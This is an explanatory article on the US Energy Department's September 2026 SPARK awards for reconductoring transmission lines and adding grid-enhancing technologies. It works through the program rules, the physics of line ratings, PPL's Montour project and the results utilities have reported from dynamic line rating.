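# How the US Energy Department's September 2026 grid awards are meant to add 23 gigawatts from existing power lines

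## What the Energy Department announced in September 2026

SPARK (Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring and other Key Advanced Transmission Technology Upgrades) is a US government program, run by the Department of Energy's Office of Electricity, that pays part of the cost of getting more out of existing power lines. On 24 September 2026, the department announced its "intention to help fund" 31 projects in 26 states (*Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States*, 2026). It expects the recipients to reconductor or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of transmission line, which means hanging higher-capacity wires on the existing towers or replacing the towers as well. It also expects them to install grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) across nearly 21,000 miles. These are sensors, controls and software that let a line carry more power on its existing wires. The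 department says the work will make over 23 gigawatts of additional capacity available. The projects would cost $5.25 billion, of which $1.9 billion would be federal money.

The second mileage is about fourteen times the first, but the two measure different kinds of work. Crews have to work on every mile of new wire, while a few sensors or a software change in a control room can cover a long stretch of line.

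### Selection and award

When the department announced the funding, it had only chosen the applicants it would negotiate with. The announcement uses the careful phrase "intention to help fund", but other wording is looser. The same release uses "will receive" for the projects' funding, Howland (2026) uses "get" in the headline *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding*, and the Pennsylvania utility PPL told the Associated Press that it is receiving $71.5 million.

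Under the Department of Energy's *Notice of Funding Opportunity Part 1*, officials select applications "for award negotiations". If the talks succeed, the department and the applicant sign a cooperative agreement, a form of grant in which the department takes a substantial part in the work. Applicants in two of the three funding categories must also submit a cybersecurity plan before they get any money. The department's *SPARK Informational Webinar* schedules the awards for between October 2026 and January 2027 and tells applicants to be ready for "fast-paced negotiations".

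Later statements mostly kept to the distinction between selection and award. Pattanaik (2026), in *US DoE selects Three Corners Connector for SPARK programme*, reported in October that the department had chosen that project "to enter negotiations for potential funding". On 13 October the department announced $250 million for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, under Grid Resilience and Innovation Partnerships (GRIP), the wider program to which SPARK belongs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States to Strengthen Reliability* (2026) uses "award" for that money and "selection" for TVA's place in SPARK. It adds that final federal funding, scope and schedules still depend on signed agreements and on environmental, permitting, regulatory and Tribal reviews, so even an "award" can come before the final terms.

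Selections sometimes fall through. In *Awarded Projects for the Long-Duration Energy Storage Demonstrations Lab Call*, a page about a different program, the Department of Energy allows either side to end negotiations and lists a Sandia National Laboratory project as no longer moving forward. The Department of Energy (2026) also warned at the top of a March list of research selections that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award". Neither page sets terms for SPARK, but they show how the department ordinarily treats a selection.

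Even after an award is signed, SPARK projects will face periodic "go/no-go" reviews, at which the department may stop paying because of slow progress, a lack of funds or a change in its own strategic direction. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, reports in *Continued uncertainty* (2026) that the department announced 321 award terminations in October 2025, worth about $7.56 billion. By April 2026 the department had apparently reinstated some of the cancelled projects, including 13 GRIP projects, according to Latitude Media's *DOE sends a list of retained projects to Congress*.

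### From the 2021 infrastructure law to SPARK

Congress provided the money in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, under President Biden. Three sections of that law authorize GRIP, which offers up to $10.5 billion over five years to states, tribes, utilities and others who compete for it. The department held two earlier rounds, for fiscal years 2022–2023 and 2023–2024. SPARK is the third, renamed, according to the funding notice, to clarify the program's "new emphasis".

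That emphasis came from Speed to Power, a separate initiative that the Office of Electricity launched on 18 September 2025 to shorten the time it takes to develop large transmission and generation projects. The Department of Energy's *Speed to Power Initiative* page is subtitled "Accelerating Large-scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race". It also repeats a warning from the department's July 2025 reliability report that blackouts could become up to 100 times as frequent by 2030 if reliable plants keep retiring and no new firm capacity replaces them. In the fall the department asked companies and grid planners which projects they could build soon and what stood in the way, and it used the answers in shaping the SPARK call.

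The call came out on 12 March 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (2026), officials asked for short concept papers by 2 April and full applications by 20 May, and expected to choose in August. They chose in September. (Anyone checking these dates will find an issue date of 25 February, and earlier deadlines, on the SPARK page of the Department of Energy. The official listing, NETL's *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA)* (2026), has 12 March and 20 May, in agreement with the release and the webinar slides.)

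The new name did not change the underlying law, so the call kept one funding category, or "topic area", for each of the three sections.

| Topic area | Who could apply | What the department wanted | Awards it expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Resilience | Grid operators, transmission owners, generators, storage operators, distribution providers, fuel suppliers | New conductors and other line technologies that also make disruptions rarer or less severe | 5–10 |
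| Smart Grid | Companies, nonprofits, universities, state and local governments, tribes | Monitoring and control of lines; new conductors only in support of that | 25–40 |
| Grid Innovation | States, groups of states, tribes, local governments, utility commissions | Large upgrades across jurisdictions, especially between planning regions | 3–8 |

Utilities could not lead applications in the last category, which probably explains why state agencies from Colorado, Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma are among the recipients. The expected numbers of awards add up to between 33 and 58, so the 31 selections are two below the low end.

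### What the call favored

The department gave priority to three kinds of project. The first was reconductoring lines with advanced conductors, which carry more current than conventional wires and sag less. The second was equipment that raises the usable capacity of existing lines in real time. The department calls both of these advanced transmission technologies (ATTs). The third was large upgrades that span regions, along with the joint planning they need.

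Applicants had to show how they would expand transfer capability, the amount of power that the network can reliably move from one area to another. Raising the rating of one line does not always increase transfer capability, because the next line may have a lower limit. The notice sets benchmarks of at least 50 percent more power-carrying or transfer capability from physical work such as reconductoring, and at least 25 percent more from operational and digital measures. Not every project had to meet these benchmarks, because they are part of a longer list of benefits and a project had to support at least one. But every applicant had to submit transfer capability in megawatts before and after the project, supported by engineering models or performance data.

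The work also had to use existing rights of way, the strips of land on which a company may build and maintain a line. A project that stays within one avoids most of the process of acquiring a new route.

The department refused to consider projects that include wind or solar generation, saying it wanted near-term additions of "dispatchable" capacity, meaning plants that operators can turn up on demand. It also ruled out early-stage technology. It did not want standalone substation replacements under Grid Resilience or standalone reconductoring under Smart Grid.

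### Why speed became a priority

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, are the main reason for the hurry, and they are going up faster than the power plants to supply them. Levy and Daly (2026), in *Energy Department will spend $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*, reported the announcement for the Associated Press from a PPL facility in Allentown, Pennsylvania. According to PPL, two data centers began operating in the area it serves during 2026, and companies are building another six. Together with others in advanced planning, they could quintuple its peak demand by 2032.

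Reviewers considered speed when they scored applications, because an upgrade that takes as long as a new line is not much help with that kind of growth. Technical approach and impact made up 40 percent of the score, and under that heading reviewers judged whether a project would have an effect in the near term and how quickly it could reach its technical objectives.

The projects' timing is less certain. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that work should begin right away and hoped for some gains before this winter, and Howland reported that the department expects the projects online in "record time". But the call allows projects about 48 months, so a recipient that signs in January 2027 could still be building at the end of 2030 and be on schedule. Gains before this winter are more plausible from sensors and software than from a rebuilt line.

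### What a power line carries

Levy and Daly wrote that the projects should "produce" more than 23 gigawatts of additional capacity, enough for 16 million homes. The word "produce" is misleading because power lines only carry electricity from generators to customers, and they lose a little of it as heat on the way.

More line capacity therefore helps only when lines are congested, meaning that a power plant could generate more and customers elsewhere want its output, but the line between them is full. If the plant is already generating all it can, a larger line won't deliver any more power from it. The 2021 law reflects this difference, since it bars the use of Grid Resilience money to build new generating plants.

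Power is the rate at which electrical energy flows. Engineers measure it in watts; a megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is the total delivered over time. A line that carries 400 megawatts delivers 400 megawatt-hours in one hour and 9,600 in a day. The 23 gigawatts are the additional power that could flow at once. The extra energy delivered over a year depends on how often that capacity is used.

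Two quantities set the power on a line. Current, in amperes, is the rate at which electric charge moves through the conductor, which is the wire itself. Voltage, in volts, is the electrical pressure that drives the current. Most transmission lines carry alternating current on three conductors, or three bundles of them, and the current in each peaks a third of a cycle after the one before. For such a three-phase line

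P = √3 × V × I

where P is the power, V the voltage between any two of the conductors and I the current in each one. The √3 comes from the way engineers quote the voltage. Measured from one conductor to the neutral point of the system, the voltage is V/√3, so each conductor carries (V/√3) × I, and three of them carry √3 × V × I.

A 230-kilovolt (230,000-volt) line with 1,000 amperes in each conductor carries about 398 megawatts, or about 133 megawatts per conductor. These figures assume a power factor of 1, meaning voltage and current rise and fall exactly together. In practice their timing differs slightly, and at a power factor of 0.95 the line would deliver about 378 megawatts of useful power.

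Under the formula, a line carries more power if either its voltage or its current rises. Raising the voltage on an existing line can mean replacing much of the equipment, because the insulators, transformers and clearance between wires and ground all have to suit the higher voltage. If the voltage stays at 230 kilovolts, raising the current to 1,250 amperes gives about 498 megawatts and raising it to 1,500 amperes gives about 598, which are the 25 and 50 percent gains in the department's benchmarks.

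An operator can't send 1,500 amperes down the old wire because of the line rating, the most current or power that the line may carry. Current heats a conductor, which makes it lengthen and sag toward the ground, or in the worst case damages it permanently. SPARK's two main methods both address this limit. Reconductoring installs a wire that can safely carry more current, while some GETs measure how much the existing wire can carry under present weather conditions.

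## Replacing the wires on existing lines

A current that barely warms a wire on a windy night can overheat it on a still summer afternoon, so every line rating assumes particular weather. Engineers calculate the rating, in amperes, from a heat balance that uses the assumed weather and the highest temperature they will allow the conductor to reach.

### How heat limits the current

A conductor at a steady temperature loses heat as fast as it gains it:

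I²R + S = C + E

Each term is a flow of heat, in watts, for one meter of conductor. I is the current in amperes and R is the resistance of that meter in ohms, so I²R is the heat that the current produces. S is the heat the conductor absorbs from the sun. C is the heat that moving air carries away, and E is the heat the conductor radiates to its surroundings. Solving for the current gives

I = √[(C + E − S) / R]

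The usual American method for calculating these terms is Standard 738 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. R must be the resistance at the conductor's operating temperature, because aluminum's resistance is nearly 30 percent higher at 100 °C than at 25 °C.

Take "Drake", a common conductor 1.108 inches thick, with 26 aluminum strands around a core of seven steel ones. (Manufacturers name conventional conductors after birds.) Catalogs rate it at 907 amperes for a wire at 75 °C, in full sun, with the air at 25 °C and a crosswind of 2 feet per second, a slow walking pace. Under those conditions each meter loses about 68.5 watts to the wind and 17.0 by radiation, gains 14.1 from the sun, and has a resistance of 0.0000869 ohm. The formula gives

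I = √[(68.5 + 17.0 − 14.1) / 0.0000869] ≈ 906 amperes

which is within an ampere of the catalog. On a 230-kilovolt line, 907 amperes comes to about 361 megawatts.

If the utility lets the same wire reach 100 °C, its rating in the same weather rises to about 1,120 amperes. Utilities set different temperature limits, so a percentage gain from new wire is hard to interpret without knowing the limit used for the old rating.

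Ordinary conductors can't run much hotter than that for long. Manufacturers harden the aluminum by drawing it into strands, and at around 100 °C it slowly softens again and permanently loses strength. Sag is the other problem. For a span of length L between two towers of equal height, the length of wire is roughly

length = L + 8D² / (3L)

where D is the sag at the middle. A 1,000-foot span that sags 30 feet holds only about 1,002.4 feet of wire. Warming a steel-core aluminum conductor by 75 °C lengthens it by about 17 inches, and the formula then gives a sag of almost 38 feet. (The real figure is slightly lower, because the wire shortens a little as its tension falls.) A foot and a half of extra wire has brought the line nearly 8 feet closer to the ground, where safety codes require a minimum clearance.

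### What a different core changes

In a conventional conductor, known as ACSR ("aluminum conductor steel reinforced"), the aluminum carries nearly all the current and the steel core supplies much of the strength. The alternatives, known collectively as high-temperature low-sag conductors, change the core, the aluminum or both. The figures below are typical, but individual products vary.

| Conductor | Core | Aluminum | Continuous temperature limit | Core's expansion per °C, in millionths |
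|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSR (conventional) | Steel | Hardened | 75–100 °C | 11.5 |
| ACSS (steel supported) | Steel | Softened at the factory | 200–250 °C | 11.5 |
| Invar core | Nickel-iron alloy | Heat-resistant alloy | About 210 °C | About 3 |
| ACCR (composite reinforced) | Ceramic fibers in aluminum | Heat-resistant alloy | About 210 °C | About 6 |
| ACCC (composite core) | Carbon and glass fibers in resin | Softened at the factory | About 180 °C | About 2 |

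Aluminum softened at the factory has no hardness left to lose when it gets hot, and the wire's core carries almost all of the tension. The heat-resistant alloys instead contain a little zirconium, which lets the aluminum keep its strength at high temperatures.

The core also determines how much the line sags. Aluminum expands about twice as much as steel, so as the conductor heats up, the aluminum goes slack around the core, and from then on the wire lengthens only as fast as the core does. If the core alone sets the length, the 1,000-foot span with a carbon-fiber core would sag about 31.5 feet at 180 °C, compared with 38 feet for the conventional wire at 100 °C. An ACSS conductor would sag about 41 feet at 200 °C. ACSS is a cheaper way to get a wire that can run hot, but a line with no spare clearance may not be able to use the wire's full temperature range unless crews string it tighter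 or raise some towers.

A light core also leaves room for more aluminum. Drake weighs 1,093 pounds per 1,000 feet, of which 344 pounds are steel. The core of a carbon-fiber conductor of the same diameter weighs about 90 pounds. Manufacturers usually surround it with wedge-shaped aluminum strands, which fit together with fewer gaps than round ones. The carbon-fiber conductor has about 28 percent more aluminum than Drake but weighs slightly less, so it puts about the same load on the towers.

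At the same temperature, 28 percent more aluminum means about 22 percent less resistance. That raises the 75 °C rating from 907 to about 1,030 amperes, a gain of only 13 percent. Temperature does most of the work. At 180 °C, in the same weather, each meter loses 211.7 watts to the wind and 85.7 by radiation, while the sun still adds 14.1. With a resistance of about 0.000091 ohm, the formula gives

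I = √[(211.7 + 85.7 − 14.1) / 0.000091] ≈ 1,760 amperes

or about 700 megawatts at 230 kilovolts. This is 94 percent more than Drake's catalog rating, but only about 58 percent more than Drake at 100 °C.

The new wire also loses more power when it runs at its limit. Its current then produces about 283 watts of heat per meter, compared with 71 for the old wire at 75 °C. Over 30 miles and three conductors, the loss is about 41 megawatts instead of 10, so losses quadruple while the power carried roughly doubles. But most lines spend little of the year at their limit. At the old wire's 907 amperes, the new wire would run at about 65 °C and lose about a quarter less power than the old one.

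The Department of Energy favored advanced conductors but allowed Grid Resilience applicants to reach the same 50 percent target with conventional ones, according to the slides in its *Speed to Power through Accelerated Reconductoring*. A carbon-fiber-core wire of Drake's diameter would reach a 50 percent higher rating at a little over 110 °C. A conventional wire would have to be much bigger. "Lapwing", whose catalog rating is about 50 percent above Drake's, has twice as much aluminum, is more than a third thicker and weighs over 60 percent more. Towers designed for Drake may not be able to hold it, in which case the utility has to consider a rebuild.

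### Reconductoring and rebuilding

In reconductoring, crews typically use the old wire to pull the new one into place, fit new clamps and joints, and strengthen or replace the few towers that need it. A rebuild costs more and takes longer, but the new towers can be taller, hold heavier wire, carry a second circuit or support a higher voltage.

The department's public language does not clearly distinguish between replacing only the wires and replacing the towers too. In March, the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, relayed the department's definition of reconductoring as "replacing existing power lines with higher capacity conductors". Read literally, that could include new towers. In its funding notice, NETL asked for "reconductoring or other infrastructure upgrades".

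The Department of Energy also did not say how much of its 1,500 miles is reconductoring and how much is rebuilding. The mileage is therefore a poor guide to cost or added capacity, since a mile of new wire on old towers and a mile of entirely new line count the same.

Utilities distinguish reconductoring from rebuilding when they apply for permission to build. PPL Electric Utilities' *Letter of Notification* (2024) asked Pennsylvania's utility commission to let the company "reconductor" about a third of a mile of a 230-kilovolt line between Springfield and Gilbert. PPL Electric Utilities' *Letter of Notification* (2025) asked to "rebuild" the two circuits between its Montour and Saegers substations. PPL filed both under the same chapter of the state code and planned to start construction on each project only after the commission approved it. Even a short reconductoring job can therefore require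 a regulator's approval, although it needs no new route.

A rebuild can be the better choice where demand is growing quickly. PPL Electric Utilities' *Sunbury Frackville Project* describes a plan to rebuild about 37 miles of 230-kilovolt line and add a switchyard, where lines meet and operators can switch power between them. The company expects demand in the area to grow, partly because of one large customer. Putting new wire on the old towers would have been less work, but a utility that expects to need a much larger line within a few years may prefer to rebuild right away instead of replacing the wire first.

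### How much capacity utilities have gained

*U.S. DOE launches $1.9 billion program to add advanced technologies* (Jaffe, 2026) cites a report by the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of grid engineers and planners. The group puts the gain from reconductoring with the most advanced conductors at 25 to 100 percent, depending on the type of conductor and on "system limitations". Such a wide range is unsurprising, since in the Drake example the gain rises from 13 percent to 94 percent when only the permitted temperature of the new wire changes.

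The group also says that reconductoring is in many cases the cheapest and fastest way to relieve a shortage of capacity, especially where problems with permits, sites or outages rule out a full rebuild.

Jaffe's article describes one completed example. American Electric Power, a large utility, upgraded two 345-kilovolt lines in Texas, each 120 miles long, and increased their capacity by 40 percent without new rights of way. Those 240 miles equal about a sixth of the mileage that SPARK is meant to reconductor or rebuild. But a 40 percent gain would fall short of the department's 50 percent benchmark for physical upgrades. Jaffe doesn't give the cost or the old and new ratings in megawatts. He also doesn't say whether the 40 percent refers to the heat limit of the wires or to the power the lines can deliver in practice, which can be quite different on lines of that length.

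Zach Zimmerman, who heads a trade group for makers of high-performance conductors, told Jaffe that these conductors are a fast and affordable way to "double capacity" without new rights of way. He has an interest in saying so, but doubling is within the range the engineers gave. He added that long-term growth in demand will also require large new lines.

Ameren, a Midwestern utility, says new conductors could more than double capacity on two of its line segments, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan* (2026). The SPARK application that includes them is for a $75.6 million project and requests $37.0 million of that from the department. The total also covers work on line ratings that adjust to the weather, so the new conductors account for only part of it.

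### When new wire adds little

The heat limit matters most on short lines. On longer ones, voltage and stability can limit the power first, and new wire does almost nothing about either. If the voltage is the same at both ends of a line, and one ignores its resistance, the power it carries is

P = (V² / X) × sin δ

P is in megawatts when V is in kilovolts and X is in ohms. X is the reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the magnetic fields around the conductors. The angle δ is how far the voltage at the receiving end lags in its cycle behind the voltage at the sending end. The power peaks at V²/X, when δ is 90 degrees. Operators stay far below that angle because a disturbance could otherwise push the generators at the two ends out of step.

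A 230-kilovolt line with one conductor per phase has a reactance of roughly 0.8 ohm per mile. Over 30 miles that comes to 24 ohms, and V²/X is about 2,200 megawatts, so the carbon-fiber wire would reach its heat limit of 700 megawatts long before stability became a problem. Over 150 miles the reactance is 120 ohms and V²/X falls to about 440 megawatts. If operators hold δ to 30 degrees, they can send only about 220 megawatts, which is less than the 361 megawatts that plain Drake could carry without overheating. Replacing Drake with a better wire would add almost no capacity, because reactance depends mainly on the diameter of the conductors and the distance between them, and a new wire of the same size in the same position has nearly the same reactance.

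Voltage can become a problem at shorter distances because it drops along a heavily loaded line. As a rule of thumb, this drop begins to matter more than heat beyond about 50 miles. Utilities can respond with other equipment, such as capacitors that cancel part of the line's reactance. American Electric Power's 120-mile lines are well beyond that distance, so it matters what their 40 percent gain measures.

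Equipment at the ends of the line can also limit how much of the new capacity is usable. All the current passes through circuit breakers, switches and measuring devices in the substations, and the line can carry no more than the weakest of them. If the new wire can carry 1,760 amperes but a switch can carry only 1,200, the line's rating is 1,200 amperes, a gain of 32 percent over Drake instead of 94 percent. A replacement switch costs little compared with miles of wire, but the utility has to include it in the plan.

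The same reasoning applies where a line changes owners. PPL asked to reconductor the Springfield–Gilbert line up to the point where another company's ownership begins. If the other company's wire can carry less power, it still limits how much the whole line can carry.

Some towers can't support new wire. A conductor pulls hardest on the towers at the ends and corners of a line, and ice and wind add to the load. An advanced conductor with the same diameter and weight as the old one adds little load, but the towers may still have corroded steel or weak foundations. If the utility has to replace many of them, reconductoring loses much of its advantage in cost and speed.

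Replacing the wires temporarily reduces the grid's capacity, because crews usually switch the line off while they work and other lines have to carry its power. Grid operators therefore tend to allow these outages in spring and fall, when demand is low. Congested lines, which are the most worth upgrading, are also the hardest to take out of service. Specialized crews can replace some wires while the line is live, but this is slower and more expensive.

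### PPL's Montour project

PPL Electric Utilities (2026) calls its SPARK project the Montour Grid Resilience and Advanced Reconductoring Project. Levy and Daly report that the $71.5 million in federal money is for modernizing an existing high-voltage line across roughly 30 miles of northern Pennsylvania. The project's name suggests advanced conductors on existing towers, but it doesn't specify the type of conductor or rule out some new towers.

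Based on the program's rules, PPL's project should cost at least $143 million in total, or about $4.8 million per mile. The Department of Energy expected to make awards of $10 million to $100 million under Grid Resilience, up to $50 million under Smart Grid and at least $100 million under Grid Innovation. PPL's $71.5 million grant fits only the Grid Resilience range, and the project's name fits that category too. Grid Resilience recipients have to pay at least half of the cost unless they are small utilities, and PPL is far too large to count as one. If PPL pays the average share for SPARK recipients, about 64 percent, the total would be nearly $200 million.

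The total may include substation equipment and some new towers, so neither figure is the price of installing the wire alone. The grant could also change, because the department's list of selected applications gives only the funding each one requested, according to EconoTimes' *FirstEnergy Plans Grid Technology Trial on Pennsylvania Transmission Line* (2026).

Levy and Daly do not give the line's voltage or its old and new ratings. PPL's 2025 request to rebuild the Montour–Saegers circuits is not a safe source for these figures, because a shared place name does not make the two projects the same. Those circuits run between two substations that connect 230-kilovolt and 69-kilovolt equipment. The request was for a rebuild, and PPL expected to start construction in August 2025, more than a year before the department chose the SPARK projects.

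At about 30 miles, PPL's line is more likely to be limited by heat than by voltage or stability, which is encouraging for reconductoring. The department's target for reconductoring under Grid Resilience gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If the line were a single 230-kilovolt circuit with conductors like Drake, a 50 percent increase would raise its rating from about 361 to about 542 megawatts. The figures would be quite different with two circuits or another voltage.

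If PPL uses the full 48 months the program allows and can take the line out of service only in mild weather, it will have about eight spring and fall seasons to replace the wire.

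## Raising the limits of existing wires with sensors and controls

PPL has already used dynamic line rating, which updates a line's limit as the weather changes, to raise the ratings of other lines without replacing any wire. The other two main grid-enhancing technologies (GETs), power flow control and topology optimization, don't change ratings but move power from full lines to lines with spare capacity. EPRI (2025), the utilities' research institute, also counts advanced conductors as GETs. The Department of Energy doesn't, so its figure of nearly 21,000 miles of GETs excludes the miles of new wire.

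### Ratings that follow the weather

A static rating is a fixed limit, sometimes with one value for summer and another for winter. Engineers base it on unfavorable weather (warm air, strong sun and very little wind) so that the line stays safe in nearly every hour. In most hours the weather is more favorable, and the line could carry more.

An ambient-adjusted rating replaces the assumed air temperature with the actual or forecast one, and can also allow for the lack of sun at night. It still assumes a light wind and needs little more than a temperature forecast. In 2021, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered the companies it oversees to adopt such ratings for near-term use and update them hourly, with an original deadline of July 2025.

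A dynamic rating also accounts for wind and often uses measurements from the wire itself. The table applies the heat balance to Drake, a common steel-core conductor, with a temperature limit of 75 °C and wind blowing straight across the wire. The last column gives the power on a 230-kilovolt line.

| Air temperature | Wind, feet per second | Sun | Rating, amperes | Change from catalog | Megawatts |
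|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C (catalog) | 2 | Full | 906 | – | 361 |
| 25 °C | 2 | None | 992 | +9% | 395 |
| 10 °C | 2 | Full | 1,050 | +16% | 418 |
| 25 °C | 10 | Full | 1,413 | +56% | 563 |
| 35 °C | 2 | Full | 795 | −12% | 317 |
| 35 °C | 0 | Full | 549 | −39% | 219 |

A light breeze of 10 feet per second, about 7 miles per hour, raises a line's rating far more than a 15-degree drop in temperature does. But wind is much harder to predict than temperature. It changes from one valley to the next, and wind blowing along the wire removes only about 40 percent as much heat as wind blowing across it.

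The size of a claimed gain depends on which older rating it is compared with. On a 10 °C day with a wind of 3.5 feet per second, a Drake conductor could carry about 1,200 amperes, about a third more than its static rating but only 14 percent more than its ambient-adjusted rating. A company that uses the static rating for comparison therefore counts an improvement that FERC's order already requires as part of its new sensors' gain.

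### From a sensor to an operator's limit

Some sensors clamp onto the wire, and others measure the weather beside it. A system that the Midwestern utility Ameren chose some time ago sends readings of a line's load, temperature and clearance to rating software, according to Lindsey Systems' *Ameren Services, Inc. selects Lindsey Manufacturing's Next Generation SMARTLINE Dynamic Line Rating*. The software must then use readings taken at the line's present current to calculate the highest current the line could safely carry.

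Suppose a sensor on a Drake conductor measures a current of 600 amperes and a wire temperature of 45 °C, in full sun and 25 °C air. Each meter of wire gains 28.2 watts of heat from the current and 14.1 from the sun. If its temperature is steady, it must also lose 42.3 watts. Radiation removes 5.9 watts, so the air carries away the other 36.4, or 1.82 watts per degree of difference between the wire and the air.

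At its 75 °C limit the wire would be 50 degrees hotter than the air, and the same wind would remove about 91 watts. Radiation would remove another 17.0. After subtracting the sun's 14.1, the net cooling is about 94 watts per meter, or 32 percent more than the 71.4 watts in the catalog's weather. Because heat grows with the square of the current, the rating rises only with the square root of the cooling:

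new rating / old rating = √(94 / 71.4) = √1.32 ≈ 1.15

A wind of about 3.5 feet per second instead of 2 is enough to let the wire carry 15 percent more current, about 1,040 amperes instead of 906. On a 230-kilovolt line, that adds about 54 megawatts.

The software repeats the calculation along the line, because the hottest or lowest-hanging span sets the limit for the whole line. It lowers the rating if a switch or transformer at either end can carry less than the wire. Then it forecasts the rating for the coming hours, usually with a safety margin, and sends the forecast to the control room.

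Pitch Aeronautics, an Idaho company, describes such a system in its account of an earlier project with the utility Idaho Power. A drone attaches sensors to the shield wire, the grounded wire that protects a line from lightning, and the sensors measure weather and sag. Pitch's software combines their readings with weather station data and forecasts to predict dynamic, ambient-adjusted and emergency ratings. An emergency rating is a higher limit that applies to a line for a short time after another line fails. Operators need it in advance because they plan each hour's flows so that losing any one line will not overload the rest.

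Customers save money only if the market also uses the new ratings. Grid operators run software that picks the cheapest set of power plants whose output the lines can carry. If the software still uses a line's old limit, a cheap plant behind that line can't sell more power, even when the wire is cool enough to carry it. PPL uses its dynamic ratings in both real-time operation and the market, and says it is the first US utility to do so, according to Daily Energy Insider's *PPL recognized for use of dynamic line rating*.

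Many shield wires contain optical fibers that can act as sensors. Utilities installed the fibers for communications, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright was probably referring to them when he spoke of using fibers already in the lines. Equipment in a substation sends pulses of laser light down a fiber, and the glass scatters a little of each pulse back. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the delay shows where an echo came from. An echo from 10 kilometers away returns after 100 microseconds. Changes in the echo reveal the fiber's temperature, strain and vibration.

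A single fiber can therefore provide readings along many miles of line without anyone climbing a tower. But the shield wire carries almost none of the line's current, so its temperature differs from the conductor's. Engineers can estimate the wind from the shield wire's vibration and cooling, but they then need the heat balance to calculate a rating. A few advanced conductors have fibers in their cores, which avoids this problem but requires new wire. EPRI's *P35.013*, a research program on raising line ratings, lists fiber-optic sensing among the "emerging solutions" it compares with traditional methods such as reconductoring.

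### What utilities have gained

PPL's results are widely cited, but the published figures differ. Jaffe, citing the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), reports a 15 percent higher line rating and a $64 million saving in congestion costs, the extra cost of running more expensive plants because the lines from cheaper ones are full. His source appears to be ESIG's *Utility Perspectives on Making Grid-Enhancing Technologies Work* (2025). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America's Power Grid* (2025) puts the saving at over $64 million, on lines spanning 31 miles, and adds that PPL avoided a $12 million reconductoring project. Neither Jaffe nor the department says over what period PPL saved the money, or whether anything besides the sensors had changed.

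GridLab (2026), a nonprofit that analyzes energy policy, gives a nearly identical sum as an annual figure, about $65 million on a single line. It also puts the construction spending that PPL avoided at about $50 million, four times the department's figure. David Quire, PPL's chief operating officer, has testified to much smaller savings, an estimated $23 million a year with dynamic ratings on 11 major lines, according to The Record's *Electric transmission upgrades at crucial turning point*. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Unlocking Transmission Efficiency Through Grid Enhancement Solutions*, PPL reports savings of over $50 million and up to 65 percent less congestion on the lines it monitors.

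The $64 million may come from comparing an unusually congested year on one line with the year after. Congestion costs also change with fuel prices, outages and the weather, so that comparison would wrongly attribute the whole change to the sensors. Quire's annual estimate covers more lines, so it is the safer guide to what PPL's customers save.

The other results vary widely. The Department of Energy reports capacity gains of 10 to 40 percent in research by its Idaho National Laboratory, 6 to 14 percent on the utility Oncor's lines in Texas, and 25 percent in a pilot by Duquesne Light in Pennsylvania. Elia, which runs Belgium's transmission grid, averaged about 30 percent more capacity than its static ratings over 90 percent of the time, but the Center on Global Energy Policy attributes that figure to the company that supplied the system.

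These figures can't be ranked without knowing how cautious each utility's old ratings were. A utility that used to assume hot, nearly still air will gain more from the same sensors than one that assumed mild weather. However, PPL's 15 percent and Oncor's 6 to 14 percent would both fall short of the 25 percent benchmark that the department set for operational and digital measures in SPARK.

Entergy, a utility in the South, is aiming for exactly 25 percent. The opinion article *Entergy's $13.7M DOE Grant for Grid-Enhancing Tech* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the utility's four-year SPARK project covers 1,125 miles of line in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, mainly with dynamic ratings. Entergy's modeling shows possible gains of 29 to 61 percent, depending on the segment, which is well above what PPL and Oncor achieved. The project also includes substation upgrades, which may account for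 part of the difference if equipment at the ends of the lines now limits their capacity.

### Hot, still afternoons

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of dynamic line rating, which is that capacity falls on hot, still days, when customers may be running their air conditioners hardest. At 35 °C with no wind, Drake can safely carry only 549 amperes. Many utilities base their summer ratings on hotter air than the catalog does, but even a static rating for 35 °C and a light wind would be 795 amperes. An operator with live measurements would have to cut that by 31 percent. The measurements still make the line safer, because under the static rating the wire could overheat without anyone noticing.

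Planners therefore find the gains hard to count as firm capacity, which is capacity they can rely on even in the worst hours. A data center runs day and night. If it needs 400 megawatts from this line, the line's ability to carry 563 megawatts in a breeze doesn't help on a hot afternoon. Elia's 30 percent has the same problem, because the gain was smaller or absent in up to a tenth of the hours. Anyone adding up such gains for a whole country has to decide which hours to count.

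Forecasts help with part of this. Suppose the software expects a rating of 1,040 amperes tomorrow afternoon, but past errors suggest that operators can be 95 percent sure of only 950. They can then schedule power plants for a 5 percent gain instead of 15. Better wind forecasts would bring the dependable figure closer to the expected one. A forecast can't raise the line's limit on a still afternoon, but a day's warning gives operators time to start a local plant or ask large customers to use less.

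Some lines can carry more power in the same weather that makes the extra capacity useful. Where demand peaks on cold winter mornings, low temperatures raise the rating just when customers need it. The match is even better near wind farms. With a wind of 20 feet per second (about 14 miles per hour) blowing across it, Drake could carry about 1,730 amperes, or 690 megawatts, at a time when nearby turbines are usually producing a lot of power. The department excluded new wind and solar generation from SPARK projects, but the upgraded lines can still carry power from existing wind farms. The match isn't perfect, because the wind may blow along the line or a few spans may hang in a sheltered valley.

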